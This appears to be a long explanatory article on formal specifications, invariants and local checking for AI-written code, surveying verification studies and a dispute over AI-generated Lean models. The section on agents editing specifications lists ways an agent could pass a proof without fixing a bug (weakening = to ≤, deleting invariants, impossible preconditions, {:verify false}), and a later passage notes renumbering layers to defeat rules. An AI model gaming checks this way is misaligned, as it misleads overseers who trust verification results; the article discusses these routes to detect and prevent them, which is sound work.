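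The original ledger had no written invariant at all. To see how a weak one fails, suppose a programmer worries that the report might show less money than customers have, and writes this:

```python
# Invariant: balances["first"] + balances["second"] <= cached_total

def charge_fee(name):
    # requires:   name is a customer, and the invariant is true
    # ensures:    balances[name] is 5 lower, and the invariant is true
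    # may modify: balances[name], cached_total
    balances[name] -= 5
```

The verifier has to prove:

*a* + *b* ≤ *T* ⟹ (*a* − 5) + *b* ≤ *T*

This is always true, so the faulty function passes, and the report shows 100 when the customers have 95. The weakness is easy to overlook because the invariant does rule out some errors, such as a `refund` function that raises a balance without raising the total.

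People are more likely to notice a wrong specification than a missing or weak one, because it conflicts with correct code. But an agent can remove that conflict by introducing a bug. Suppose `cached_total` is yesterday's closing total, which must not change during the day, but someone specifies that the balances must always add up to it. The verifier then rejects a correct fee function. An agent told to make the proof succeed could add a line that lowers `cached_total` by 5, which would overwrite yesterday's figure.

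### Verified programs that guarantee very little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate mixes up three properties, which they call surfaces:

- **Surface A:** the verifier accepts the program.
- **Surface B:** at least one postcondition refers to a function or predicate defined in a separate specification file.
- **Surface C:** the specification captures what the user wanted.

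Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A specification file might define a predicate `MaxCorrect` that only requires the result to be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass on surfaces A and B, although the answer should be 7.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 for all their experiments. They first reproduced a 2025 system in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran this system ten times on each problem in three collections of short programming problems.

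| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | Share of accepted programs that pass surface B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 1,625 (99.1%) | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 9,731 (92.2%) | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The paper's main figure for postconditions on LiveCodeBench is 10.61%, because it doesn't count 26 accepted programs that had a postcondition but later failed to compile or run in the tests.

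About nine in ten accepted programs therefore guaranteed nothing about their results, though Dafny had still checked other properties, such as termination. The missing guarantees are probably due largely to the prompt. Its example had no postcondition, only expected outputs to compare at run time, and the model followed that pattern.

The last column also doesn't measure how many specifications were vacuous, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. A named predicate that is always true passes on surface B, while a postcondition written directly as "the result is twice *x*" fails because it uses no name from the specification file.

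The researchers then tested their own system, VCG, which requires every component to pass on surface B. On MBPP-Rust, VCG fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts, but 124 of those failed hidden tests (11.48% of the fully verified programs and 5.96% of all attempts). On part of another benchmark, VeriContest, it fully verified 1,545 of 6,870 attempts, but 229 of those failed (14.82% and 3.33%, respectively). Inadequate specifications may explain many of these failures, but so could mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

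Another 1,316 of the fully verified VeriContest programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of these (40.7%) also passed all four of VeriContest's own checks. One check tests whether the postcondition accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The 40.7% figure doesn't show how many of the other 781 programs failed that check.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the contracts themselves. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions. Each function already had a reference contract that Verus accepted.

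To pass the validity test, a file must parse, then pass checks of its names and types, and finally have all its proofs accepted by Verus. Of 13,716 files, 7,134 passed. The evaluation covered the 7,081 of these that contained an executable version of the requested function.

The triviality test checks whether Verus can prove that a contract's precondition is always false or its postcondition always true. Such a contract is worthless because it either allows no inputs or accepts every output. Only 104 of the 7,081 accepted files (1.5%) had such a contract, nearly always because of the postcondition.

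Contracts that were merely too weak were more common. In one example, a function must return a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection of [1, 2] and [3], the contract would accept [9].

To find such gaps, the researchers compared each generated contract, with precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*, with the reference contract, *P*₀ and *Q*₀. They asked Verus to prove four implications:

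- *P*₀ ⟹ *P*, so the generated contract permits every input it should
- *Q* ⟹ *Q*₀, so it guarantees everything it should
- *P* ⟹ *P*₀, so it doesn't permit extra inputs
- *Q*₀ ⟹ *Q*, so it doesn't guarantee anything extra

The first two are the conditions for a contract to refine the reference contract. If all four are true, the two contracts are equivalent. The researchers also tested each contract on concrete cases, such as a valid input paired with a wrong output.

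Of the accepted files, 42.3% passed the triviality test, the concrete cases and the comparison with the reference. Another 53.5% failed at least one, and the remaining 4.2% had incomplete checks. Failing the comparison shows only that Verus didn't find a proof, so some of the contracts that failed may not be faulty. There was firmer evidence against 44.7% of the files that failed (about 24% of all accepted files), either a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract was trivial.

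A higher acceptance rate also didn't reliably mean better contracts. Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's files for 24 percentage points more tasks than Llama's, but the two models' contracts matched the references about equally often. Both models are older, so these rates may be out of date, but ranking systems by acceptance alone is still a problem.

The references had faults too. The researchers flagged 61 as suspicious and, after review, labelled 36 of them as probably defective. One reference lacked a guarantee. With the guarantee restored, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against that reference were equivalent to it.

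### Testing a specification for weakness

Most codebases have no reference contract, but there are other ways to find a weak specification. SpecSyn, for example, mutates the program and checks whether the proof still succeeds.

The corrected fee function lowers both the balance and the total by 5. In this example, the balances start at 60 and 40, and the total starts at 100. The table compares the weak invariant (≤) with the intended one (=).

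| Change to the function | Sum of balances | Total | Proof with ≤ | Proof with = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Lower the total by 6 | 95 | 94 | fails | fails |
| Lower the total by 4 | 95 | 96 | succeeds | fails |
| Delete the line that lowers the total | 95 | 100 | succeeds | fails |
| Swap the two lines | 95 | 95 | succeeds | succeeds |

Deleting the line that lowers the total recreates the agent's original mistake. The proof with ≤ still succeeds, so a tool can report that the specification doesn't require that line. Swapping the lines doesn't change the result, so the proof should succeed then too. Someone may have to review the changes that pass the proof to decide which ones matter.

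Mutation can also miss an invariant that the code never respected. Suppose the faulty fee function's contract says only that the balance falls by 5 and nothing else changes. Deleting the function's only line or changing the 5 to a 6 makes the proof fail. The contract looks thorough because it describes exactly what the function does. A mutation in another module would reveal the gap. If a tool changes `cached_total = 100` to 99 in `report` and every proof in the program still succeeds, no specification depends on that number.

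It takes less work to give the specification a wrong result directly and check whether it is rejected. With balances of 55 and 40 and a total of 100, the weak invariant is true and the intended one is false. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used wrong outputs this way and detected 334 of 415 postconditions they had deliberately weakened. The method depends on having the right examples. Among generated contracts that passed every available concrete case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

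Preconditions need the opposite test, which is to find at least one realistic state that satisfies them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that translated into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false statement became provable.

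Invariants can have the same defect. Every operation preserves the invariant "false", because no state satisfies it before the operation. The induction still fails at the first step, because the initial state of 60, 40 and 100 doesn't satisfy the invariant, but a tool that checked only the operations would accept it.

Another useful check can be to have two authors write the specification independently and compare the results. If one writes ≤ and the other writes =, a solver can find a state on which they disagree, such as two customers with 55 and 40 and a report that shows 100. An overseer can then decide whether the report may show 100 when the customers have 95, which is easier than judging whether a formula is complete. But as the Pydantic experiment suggested, two models that read the same files may leave out the same fact.

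### Recovering rules that nobody wrote down

These tests work best when there is a specification to start from. When there isn't, programmers can look for evidence of the invariant elsewhere.

One source of specifications is the running program. In the late 1990s, Michael Ernst and colleagues developed Daikon, which records the values of variables while a program runs and reports simple relationships that held every time. From a hundred ledger transfers, it could report that the balances add up to the cached total. It could also report that the total is always 100, which was true in those runs but isn't a rule. If the runs had included the faulty fee function, Daikon would have recorded a mismatch between 95 and 100 and discarded the invariant that mattered. Daikon infers what the program does, so someone has to decide which relationships are intended.

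Callers can provide better evidence of intent. FM-Agent used them to work out what a function should do when the function's own code was wrong. In the ledger, a page that labels `cached_total` "held right now" would suggest a running total, while the label "at close of business" would suggest yesterday's figure.

Documentation can help in the same way. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python modules, infers properties from the code and documentation, and tests them. Property-based testing generates many inputs to find one that breaks a stated property. The agent looks for properties that connect several functions, not only properties of single functions, so the approach is relevant to global invariants. A failed test could mean that the code is wrong or that the agent misunderstood what the code should do.

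Past incidents can help recover missing rules because someone has already decided that the behaviour was wrong. If the company fixed a report that was 5 too high after a fee, the fix shows that the total has to match the balances. Rather than only testing that fee, a team can write an invariant that also covers refunds and interest. This only recovers rules whose violations someone has noticed.

### How much it helps to know the invariant

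Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) treats logic bugs as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work. The faulty fee function is such a bug, because it leaves a wrong total without crashing.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of four methods on 21 known bugs from the SQLite database and three image or compression libraries. In agentic code review, an AI model reads the code and looks for mistakes. In an informal correctness proof, the model argues that the code is correct without using a proof checker, and a gap in the argument may point to a bug. The other two methods combine the model with fuzzing or symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to find inputs that lead to a given result.

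The model, Claude Mythos 5, had three runs per bug with each method. In some trials it had to infer the invariant from the source code, and in others the researchers supplied the invariant.

| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
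| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

The two simplest methods worked best, and both improved greatly when the model knew the invariant. The model found the 13 bugs in the last row by reading the source code, so they are weak evidence for symbolic execution itself.

This is good evidence that much of the difficulty lies in knowing what the code is supposed to do. But the improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied the rule that the code broke, which narrowed what the model had to check. An overseer with a list of 300 invariants wouldn't know in advance which one an edit had broken.

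The scoring was also generous. A run could submit up to 1,000 inputs, and the model received credit if any of them made the faulty and fixed versions behave differently. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the violated invariant, but some inputs could have succeeded by luck.

Newer models are much better at inferring the invariant themselves. When reviewing code without being given it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. In separate work, the researchers found bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the chip-security project Caliptra and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run in the kernel. These bugs were previously undisclosed, so a model can't have learned them from public reports.

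### The dispute over 16 bug fixes

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, set off an argument about how much AI-written formal models prove. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, describe the episode. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Claude modelled the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave step by step. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of operations).

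Some people who replied took this to mean that anyone could now verify software with a prompt. Others doubted that the proofs verified anything meaningful.

Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider formalisation an excellent way to find them. Writing a formal model forces its author to state assumptions that a programmer can leave vague in ordinary code. For a queue shared by several threads, the author has to decide which operations other threads can interrupt, whether memory can run out and whether a callback can re-enter the queue. Developers can also test the real program against the finished model.

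When Claude reads TypeScript and writes Lean, the Lean model is its interpretation of the program, so a proof about the model could succeed even if the model left out an error path. For SysMoBench, researchers asked Claude to model the consensus code in etcd, a distributed database. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the protocol, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, old votes accumulated where the real code replaces them. Across leading language models, the specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

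Runtime Verification's argument is sound, though the company has an interest in it because it sells verification services. A bug found through an inaccurate model is still a bug if someone can reproduce it in the real program, but a proof that no bugs exist is only as reliable as the model. Both sides can therefore be right about the 16 fixes, which show that the method finds bugs but not how many are left.

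They also don't show that the formal proofs were responsible for finding the bugs. In Anthropic's study, once the model had the invariants, it found all 21 bugs using informal arguments and no proof checker. Careful reasoning about what the code should do may account for much of the benefit. A fair test would give one agent Lean and another only ordinary language, with the same code and budget, and compare the bugs they find and the false alarms they raise.

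Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into a formal model mechanically, using a defined meaning for each part of the programming language, so that a proof about the model is better evidence about the program. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some translation errors but can't rule out others. Neither method checks whether the proved property is the intended one.

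### When an agent can edit the specification

Suppose an agent has to get the faulty fee function through the verifier, starting from the correct invariant. It could add the line that lowers the total. If it may also edit the specification, it has several ways to pass without fixing the code:

- change = to ≤ in the invariant
- delete the invariant
- add a precondition that no call can satisfy
- in Dafny, mark the function `{:verify false}`, which makes the verifier skip its proof

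The triple {false} *C* {*Q*}, whose precondition is never true, is correct for any code *C* and any postcondition *Q* because there is no permitted starting state. Verification would then fail in the function's callers, where the precondition can't be proved. But an agent that can also edit the callers' contracts can give them the same impossible precondition, and repeat this up to a function that nothing else in the program calls.

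Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. The agent may do this without intending to deceive anyone. If it sees a proof fail and doesn't know what the total is for, it may reasonably conclude that the invariant was too strict. Training that rewards successful proofs would reinforce that conclusion whether or not it was right.

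Vero prevented this by copying only the agent's permitted text into a fresh project, and OSS-Verify prevented it by generating the theorem itself. If agents need to change specifications, a tool can at least detect when an invariant gets weaker. It has to prove that the new invariant implies the old one, and that the initial state satisfies the new one. The change from = to ≤ fails this check because 55, 40 and 100 satisfy the new invariant but not the old one. The check uses only the two versions of the invariant and the initial state, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the size of the program.

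A weaker invariant is sometimes the right one. If `cached_total` is yesterday's closing figure, the company should remove the rule that the balances must always add up to it. The tool would flag that change just as it flags an agent's attempt to hide the bug, so someone who knows what the total is for has to approve it.

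## Which invariants can be checked locally

Suppose the company has settled what `cached_total` means, and someone has written the correct invariant where agents can't weaken it. An overseer still has to check whether each edit preserves it, and reading the whole program every time would take too long. For many invariants, checking the parts that changed is enough.

An invariant is locally checkable if programmers can attach a small annotation to each part of the program so that, when every part passes its own check, the invariant must hold for the whole program. Each check may read only one part, its annotation and the annotations of the parts it refers to directly. After an edit, the overseer rechecks the changed parts and any parts that refer directly to a part whose annotation changed.

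Some global invariants can be checked locally without changing the code. For example, every call must pass the number of arguments that the function accepts, and a tool can check each call against the function's signature. Many others can be checked locally once somebody adds an annotation or reorganises the code. For the rest, such as a rule that 95% of requests must finish within 200 milliseconds, there is no known simple annotation that makes local checking possible.

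### When checking the changed part is enough

*Local Verification of Global Invariants in Concurrent Programs* (Cohen, Moskal and colleagues, 2010) gives a precise condition for checking invariants locally. In its method, every object has an invariant, which may compare the object's old and new values. An update is legal if it preserves the invariants of the objects it changes. An invariant is stable if no legal update to any object can break it.

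If every invariant is stable and the program starts in a state where they all hold, checking that each update is legal is enough. A legal update preserves the invariants of the changed objects by definition, and those of all other objects by stability. They all hold afterwards, so the same argument applies to the next update. (The method also excludes invariants such as "the counter rises at every step", which fail when nothing happens.)

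The paper's example is a counter that may only stay the same or increase by two. A second object records whether the counter is odd or even, and its invariant is stable because adding two doesn't change parity. A third object requires the counter to stay below a ceiling. The verifier rejects that invariant as unstable because an allowed increase can take the counter past the ceiling. To fix this, the programmer gives the counter a reference to the ceiling object and adds a rule that any change to the count must preserve that object's invariant. Anyone who edits the counter's code then sees that it depends on the ceiling.

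The ledger has the same fault as the ceiling, because `accounts` has no rule about the balances that the invariant in `report` depends on. This method would have rejected the invariant before anyone wrote `charge_fee`. A reference from `accounts` to the invariant would make the invariant stable and still allow fees that also update the total.

Cohen and colleagues built the method into VCC, a verifier for C that has checked tens of thousands of lines of Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtual machine software. They point out that references like these can make any invariant stable. But if a thousand invariants depend on the same counter, the counter needs a thousand references, so the annotation is no longer small.

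### Import layers

Many teams forbid circular imports, in which a module imports a second module that directly or indirectly imports the first. No check that reads only a module and its neighbours can enforce this rule without annotations. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) explains why with paths and rings. In the middle of a long chain, each module imports one module and is imported by one other. Every module in a ring is in the same position, so a local check that accepts the chain must also accept the ring.

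A layer number on each module solves the problem:

```python
# accounts.py    layer 1    imports nothing
# report.py      layer 2    imports accounts
# month_end.py   layer 3    imports accounts, report
```

The check is that every import points to a lower number. Write *L*(*m*) for the layer of module *m*, and suppose that every module passes but there is a circle in which *m*₁ imports *m*₂, and so on up to *m*ₖ, which imports *m*₁. Then:

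*L*(*m*₁) > *L*(*m*₂) > … > *L*(*m*ₖ) > *L*(*m*₁)

No number is greater than itself, so there is no such circle.

Any program without circular imports can also pass the check. Each module's number can be the length of the longest chain of imports that starts from it. If *A* imports *B*, the longest chain from *A* is at least one step longer than the longest chain from *B*, so these numbers pass.

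An agent that discovers the fee bug might make `accounts` import `report` to update the total. The check rejects this import because `report` is numbered 2, which is not lower than the 1 assigned to `accounts`. The import would create a circular dependency, but the agent can move the total into `accounts` instead.

Some harmless edits require renumbering. If two modules are both in layer 1 and one starts to import the other, the importing module has to move up. If it then reaches the layer of a module that imports it, that module has to move up too. *Predictable Verification using Intrinsic Definitions* (Murali, Rivera and Madhusudan, 2024) uses similar numbers to prove that tree structures in memory contain no cycles. The numbers can be fractions, so a new item between ranks 1 and 2 can have rank 1.5 without changing any other rank. When a change breaks the rule elsewhere, the method adds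 the affected places to a list, and the program passes only if repairs have emptied the list by the end. An agent could renumber modules in the same way, looking at one module and its neighbours at a time.

### A total that has to match only the changes

The ledger's invariant mentions every balance, but an operation can preserve it without reading them all. Write Δ for the change that an operation makes. The local rule is that the change in the total must equal the sum of the changes in the balances:

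Δ*T* = Δ*b*₁ + Δ*b*₂ + … + Δ*b*ₙ

A transfer passes because its changes to the balances add up to 0 and the total stays the same. The faulty fee function fails because it changes a balance by −5 but leaves the total unchanged.

Let *D* be the total minus the sum of all the balances. The rule is sufficient because each operation that follows it leaves *D* unchanged, so if *D* starts at zero, it stays zero. Frame conditions specify that an operation leaves every balance it doesn't list unchanged, so checking a fee involves only two numbers, even with a million customers.

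The rule keeps *D* constant but can't correct it. If someone edits the database by hand and makes the total 5 too high, every later operation will pass the check and the error will remain. A program can detect such errors by storing subtotals. Feuilloley describes a way to count items in a network using a tree, where each node stores its own value plus the sum of its children's counters. With a million balances in a binary tree, each change requires about 20 subtotal updates. A tool can then find where an error is by comparing subtotals with the two below them.

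### Annotations for common invariants

Programmers already use local checks for many kinds of invariant:

| Invariant | Annotation | Check on each part |
|---|---|---|
| Type and memory safety | a type for each parameter and result | every operation gets types it accepts |
| A rule about data inside one module | the rule, at the top of the module | every public function preserves it |
| No deadlock between locks | a rank for each lock | threads take locks in increasing rank |
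| Operations in the right order | the state required before and left after each call | each call finds the object in the required state |
| No leaked secrets | a "secret" or "public" label on data | no secret data goes to a public place |
| Threads that don't interfere | the changes each thread makes and tolerates | each thread keeps to its list, and the lists are compatible |
| Termination | a quantity that can't fall below zero | each repetition lowers it |
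| Running time | a time budget for each function | its own time plus the budgets of its calls fits |
| Allowed dependencies | a layer or group for each module | every import follows the rules |

Type checking works only if code can't evade it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a "safe mode" for code that agents write in the programming language Scala. It prohibits unsafe casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type, and reflection, which lets a running program inspect and use its own parts. Similarly, a rule about a module's hidden data fails if the module gives outside code a reference to that data.

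Deadlock occurs when threads wait forever for one another's locks. Suppose one thread transfers money from customer A to customer B and locks A's balance first, while another transfers money from B to A and locks B's balance first. Each thread can take its first lock and then wait for the one the other holds. Giving each balance a rank and having every thread lock the lower-ranked balance first prevents this, for the same reason that layer numbers prevent circular imports. Lock ranks don't prevent threads from getting stuck waiting for messages.

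An annotation sometimes has to store more than the rule mentions. *Local Reasoning for Global Graph Properties* (Krishna, Summers and Wies, 2019) examines a scheduling rule that raises the priority of a process when a higher-priority one is waiting for it. If a process with priority 3 waits for a resource held by a process with priority 2, the second process rises to 3, and so does any process it is waiting for. Storing only the highest waiting priority isn't enough, because when that process stops waiting, there is no record of the next highest. Krishna and colleagues therefore store every waiting priority at each node in the graph. Each node's priority can then be checked locally, although an update may still have to travel along a long chain.

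### Typestate and the order of operations

Typestate means including an object's current state in its type, so that the compiler can check the order of operations. This can enforce the rule that a database must log each change before applying it:

```python
def write_to_log(change: Change) -> LoggedChange: ...

def apply_change(change: LoggedChange): ...
```

If `apply_change` accepts only a `LoggedChange`, and only `write_to_log` can create one, no code can call `apply_change` without logging the change first. An agent editing a distant module gets a type error if it skips the logging step, so it doesn't need to know why the rule exists.

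This guarantees the order of the calls, but someone still has to check that `write_to_log` saves the change. Typestate can also fail when there is aliasing. If two variables refer to the same open file and the program closes it through one, the other's type may still indicate that the file is open. Ownership rules can prevent this by allowing only one usable reference.

### Secrecy labels

When programmers use contracts to keep passwords out of the log, most of the codebase needs those contracts. Labels take less work. A programmer marks passwords as secret where they enter the program and marks the log as public. The compiler tracks the data and rejects any step that copies secret data to a public place. Functions that never handle secrets need no annotation if the default label is "public".

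*Locally Checkable Proofs* (Göös and Suomela, 2011) gives a short argument for why this works. To prove that no route leads from *s* to *t* in a network, it is enough to label every point 1 or 0 so that *s* has a 1, *t* has a 0, and no link goes from a 1 to a 0. Every route from *s* then stays on points labeled 1, so none reaches *t*. Here *s* is where the password enters, *t* is the log, and the labels are the marks.

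Real programs have to release some information about secrets. A login page, for instance, shows whether the password was correct. Programmers handle this with a few approved functions that turn secret data into public data, and a person has to review each one.

Information can also leak without being copied. A program that logs "yes" whenever the password begins with *a* reveals the first letter. A stricter checker treats everything inside such a branch as secret. A function can also leak a secret by putting it in an error message that other code logs. The Scala safe mode allows exceptions despite this risk, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* relies on a separate mechanism to contain them.

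Labels can also be wrong at the source. People sometimes type their password into the username field, which the program treats as public and may log.

### Threads and distributed protocols

Checking one call at a time can miss violations that occur when threads run at once, as with the rule that stock must never go negative. Eisele wrote this rule as a small function that subtracts one if stock is positive and otherwise leaves it alone, and tested it on a thousand values from 0 to 10,000. The function is correct for any single call. But the program that checked and subtracted in separate steps could reach −1, because another caller could change the stock between them.

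Rely-guarantee reasoning adds the missing information by giving each thread a guarantee, which describes the changes it may make, and a rely condition, which describes the changes by other threads that it can tolerate. A verifier checks each thread against its own guarantee and rely condition, then checks that every thread's guarantee satisfies the others' rely conditions. In the stock example, the first caller relies on stock staying positive between its check and its subtraction. The second caller's guarantee allows it to lower stock from 1 to 0 at that moment, which violates the first caller's rely condition. If the check and the subtraction are a single indivisible step, neither caller relies on anything in between. All callers can then share one guarantee, that they lower stock only when it is positive, so the amount of checking does not grow with the number of callers.

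Some true properties have no local proof until someone adds information. *Local Proofs for Global Safety Properties* (Cohen and Namjoshi, 2009) gives the example of processes that share a critical section, a piece of code that only one process may run at a time. A shared variable *x* is 1 when the section is free and 0 when it is occupied. Each process's assertion may mention only *x* and that process's position. When *x* is 0, each assertion must allow for its own process being inside, so together the assertions allow two processes to be inside at once, although this never happens.

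Adding a variable, `last`, that records which process entered most recently fixes the proof. Process *i*'s assertion becomes "I am inside exactly when *x* = 0 and `last` = *i*". Two processes can't both be inside, because `last` can't equal both their numbers. The variable doesn't affect what the program does, so it can be ghost state. Cohen and Namjoshi's algorithm finds additions like this automatically for finite-state programs. They also cite Lamport's result that sharing every process's local state always makes a proof possible, but this gives up the benefit of a small view.

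*Towards Composable Proofs of Cache Coherence Protocols* (Camaioni, Herklotz and colleagues, 2026) applies local invariants to a much harder problem. Each core of a processor keeps copies of data in its own cache. If one cache can modify a piece of data, no other cache may hold a usable copy, or a core could read an old value. A central directory grants and records each cache's permissions, but its records can be out of date because messages take time to arrive.

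Two of their clauses are enough to show that two caches never have permission to modify the same data:

- If a cache has permission to modify, the directory records that it does.
- The directory never records that permission for two caches.

The directory may therefore list a cache that has already given up its permission, but it can't omit one that still has it. Other clauses cover messages in transit. For example, an "upgrade" message and a "downgrade" message for the same cache can't be in transit at the same time. None of the complete invariant's 14 clauses compares the contents of two caches or the messages sent to them, though the second clause above compares two directory entries.

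Earlier proofs of similar protocols used about 50 invariants, and one used 796. These counts are only roughly comparable because authors divide their formulas differently and some of the earlier proofs covered more complicated systems. The new proof covers any number of caches and takes 9,228 lines of Lean. It doesn't prove that every request eventually gets an answer. The researchers instead tested a hardware version, in one case until it had received 100,000 responses. They extended only a simpler version of the protocol to caches with several lines of data, and this extension requires the central cache to be the same size as the others.

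Splitting a system into smaller parts also helps tools that explore every state. In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) checked a protocol in which several databases must all commit a transaction or all abort it. With ten databases, a standard tool examined over 48 million states in an hour without finishing. Checking the protocol by components took 92 seconds and at most 261,002 states. Unlike the cache proof, this result covers only the ten-database case, and the researchers note that a poor choice of components can be slower than checking the whole system.

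### Time, architecture and statistics

To check termination, someone has to find a quantity that keeps falling, and the check doesn't show that the program will finish soon. A loop that counts down from 10^18 terminates, but at a billion steps per second it takes about 32 years.

A limit on running time can be checked locally if each function has a time budget. Suppose `month_end` has a budget of 100 milliseconds, needs 10 for its own work, and calls two functions with budgets of 20 and 60. The total is 90, so the check passes. If an edit raises the last budget from 60 to 80, the total is 110 and the check fails. The team must then speed something up or raise the budget of `month_end`, which may affect its callers. The same method works for memory and other quantities that add up. However, a budget has to cover the worst case, which depends on the hardware and the size of the input, so it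 is often much larger than the usual running time.

Architectural rules about imports are easy to check, for example by giving each module a layer number and allowing it to import only from lower-numbered layers. If the only goal is to prevent circular imports, an agent can choose the numbers itself, since no numbering lets a circular import pass. If the layers also express a design, such as keeping payment code independent of the user interface, an agent could defeat the rule by renumbering, so people have to set the numbers and keep agents from changing them. Other architectural goals, such as putting related code together, have no precise definition to check.

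Statistical properties are harder to check locally because they depend on the inputs a program receives in use. Suppose a request goes through ten steps, and each step meets its time limit 95% of the time. The failures could all occur on different requests, so the only guarantee is that at least 50% of requests meet all ten limits. To guarantee that 95% do, each step would have to meet its limit 99.5% of the time. Even then, a change in how customers use the program can make the measured percentages wrong without any edit to the code. The measured accuracy of a machine-learning model can become wrong for the same reason.

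### How long an annotation has to be

Distributed computing has a theory of how much annotation a local check needs. Korman, Kutten and Peleg, in *Proof labeling schemes*, introduced a model for studying this in networks of computers, called nodes. Göös and Suomela extended it. Each node receives a short string of bits, called a certificate, and looks only at the part of the network within a fixed distance. It then accepts or rejects. A scheme must satisfy two conditions:

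- If the network has the property, some set of certificates makes every node accept.
- If it doesn't, at least one node rejects, whatever the certificates are.

Layer numbers fit this definition, with modules as nodes. The second condition lets certificates come from an untrusted source, so an agent can write its own layer numbers. Göös and Suomela contrast certificates with advice, which nodes have to assume is correct. The comment "there are no circular imports" in an instruction file is advice in this sense.

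The number of bits each node needs varies enormously. The last column applies the formulas to a network of 20,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors.

| Property of the network | Bits per node | With 20,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| No route from *s* to *t* | constant | 1 bit |
| The chosen links form a tree that reaches every node | log *n* | about 15 bits |
| Every node is within three steps of every other | at least about *n* | at least 2.5 kilobytes |
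| The network is symmetric | *n*² | 50 megabytes |

The last row is also the worst case for ordinary properties of a connected network, because *n*² bits are enough to give every node a complete map. Some properties have certificates whose size doesn't depend on the network. *Local certification of local properties* (Bousquet, 2023) proves that when nodes have no identifiers, certifying that a network can be coloured with *k* colours so that neighbours always differ takes exactly log₂ *k* bits per node, rounded up. Sixteen colours therefore need 4 bits per node.

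Feuilloley explains why ruling out rings takes about log *n* bits. If the nodes of a path had only four possible certificates, there would be 16 ways to assign certificates to the two ends of a link, so a long path would contain two well-separated links with the same assignment. Cutting both links and joining the ends of the piece between them forms a ring. Every node in the ring still has the same certificates around it, so they all accept. Longer paths therefore need more possible certificates.

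The *n*² result uses two identical networks joined by a long path. Nodes in the middle of the path can't see either end, so they have to rely on their certificates. If the certificates were too short to describe an end completely, two different pairs of identical networks would have the same certificates in the middle. Someone could then join the left network of the first pair to the right network of the second, and every node would accept the mismatched pair.

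Relaxing a requirement can make the certificate much shorter. *Survey of Distributed Decision* (2016) notes that there is no short proof that the greatest distance between two nodes is exactly *k*, but a distance between *k* and 2*k* is easy to certify. Time budgets are relaxed in a similar way, because they set an upper limit on the running time instead of giving its exact value.

### How far the theory applies to code

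A program's imports, lock order and data flow form finite networks, so the theory applies to them directly. It applies only by analogy to rules about runtime behavior, because a program can have infinitely many states and each check may require a proof.

A property that needs a large certificate can still be easy for an overseer to check. The theory assumes that each node sees only its neighbourhood, but a tool can read all the imports in a program with 20,000 modules and search for cycles in seconds. Layer numbers still help an agent, which can use them to tell from a few lines whether an import is allowed before writing it.

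The result about matching ends has a practical counterpart in duplicated code. Suppose a company has one copy of its fee calculation on its server and another in its mobile app, and the copies must stay identical. Checking with certainty that they match requires the full text of at least one, but comparing 256-bit fingerprints would reveal practically any accidental difference. Matching fingerprints don't prove that the copies are identical, because two different texts can have the same fingerprint. If the copies are in different programming languages, even the full texts may not show whether they always give the same answer.

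### Why no check accepts every correct program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. The same limit applies to the ledger. Take any program *P* that doesn't touch the ledger, and write:

```python
def month_end():
    run(P)
    balances["first"] -= 5
```

A program that runs some code *P*, which cannot itself break the invariant, and then executes a statement that does will break the invariant if *P* finishes and preserve it if *P* runs forever. A tool that always gave the right answer about the invariant would therefore also determine whether *P* finishes, which no tool can do for every *P*. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do.

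A practical checker avoids the problem by rejecting some correct programs. The rule about changes rejects `month_end` because it lowers a balance by 5 without changing the total. If *P* never finishes, that rejection is a false alarm, but few programmers would want to keep a function that never finishes.

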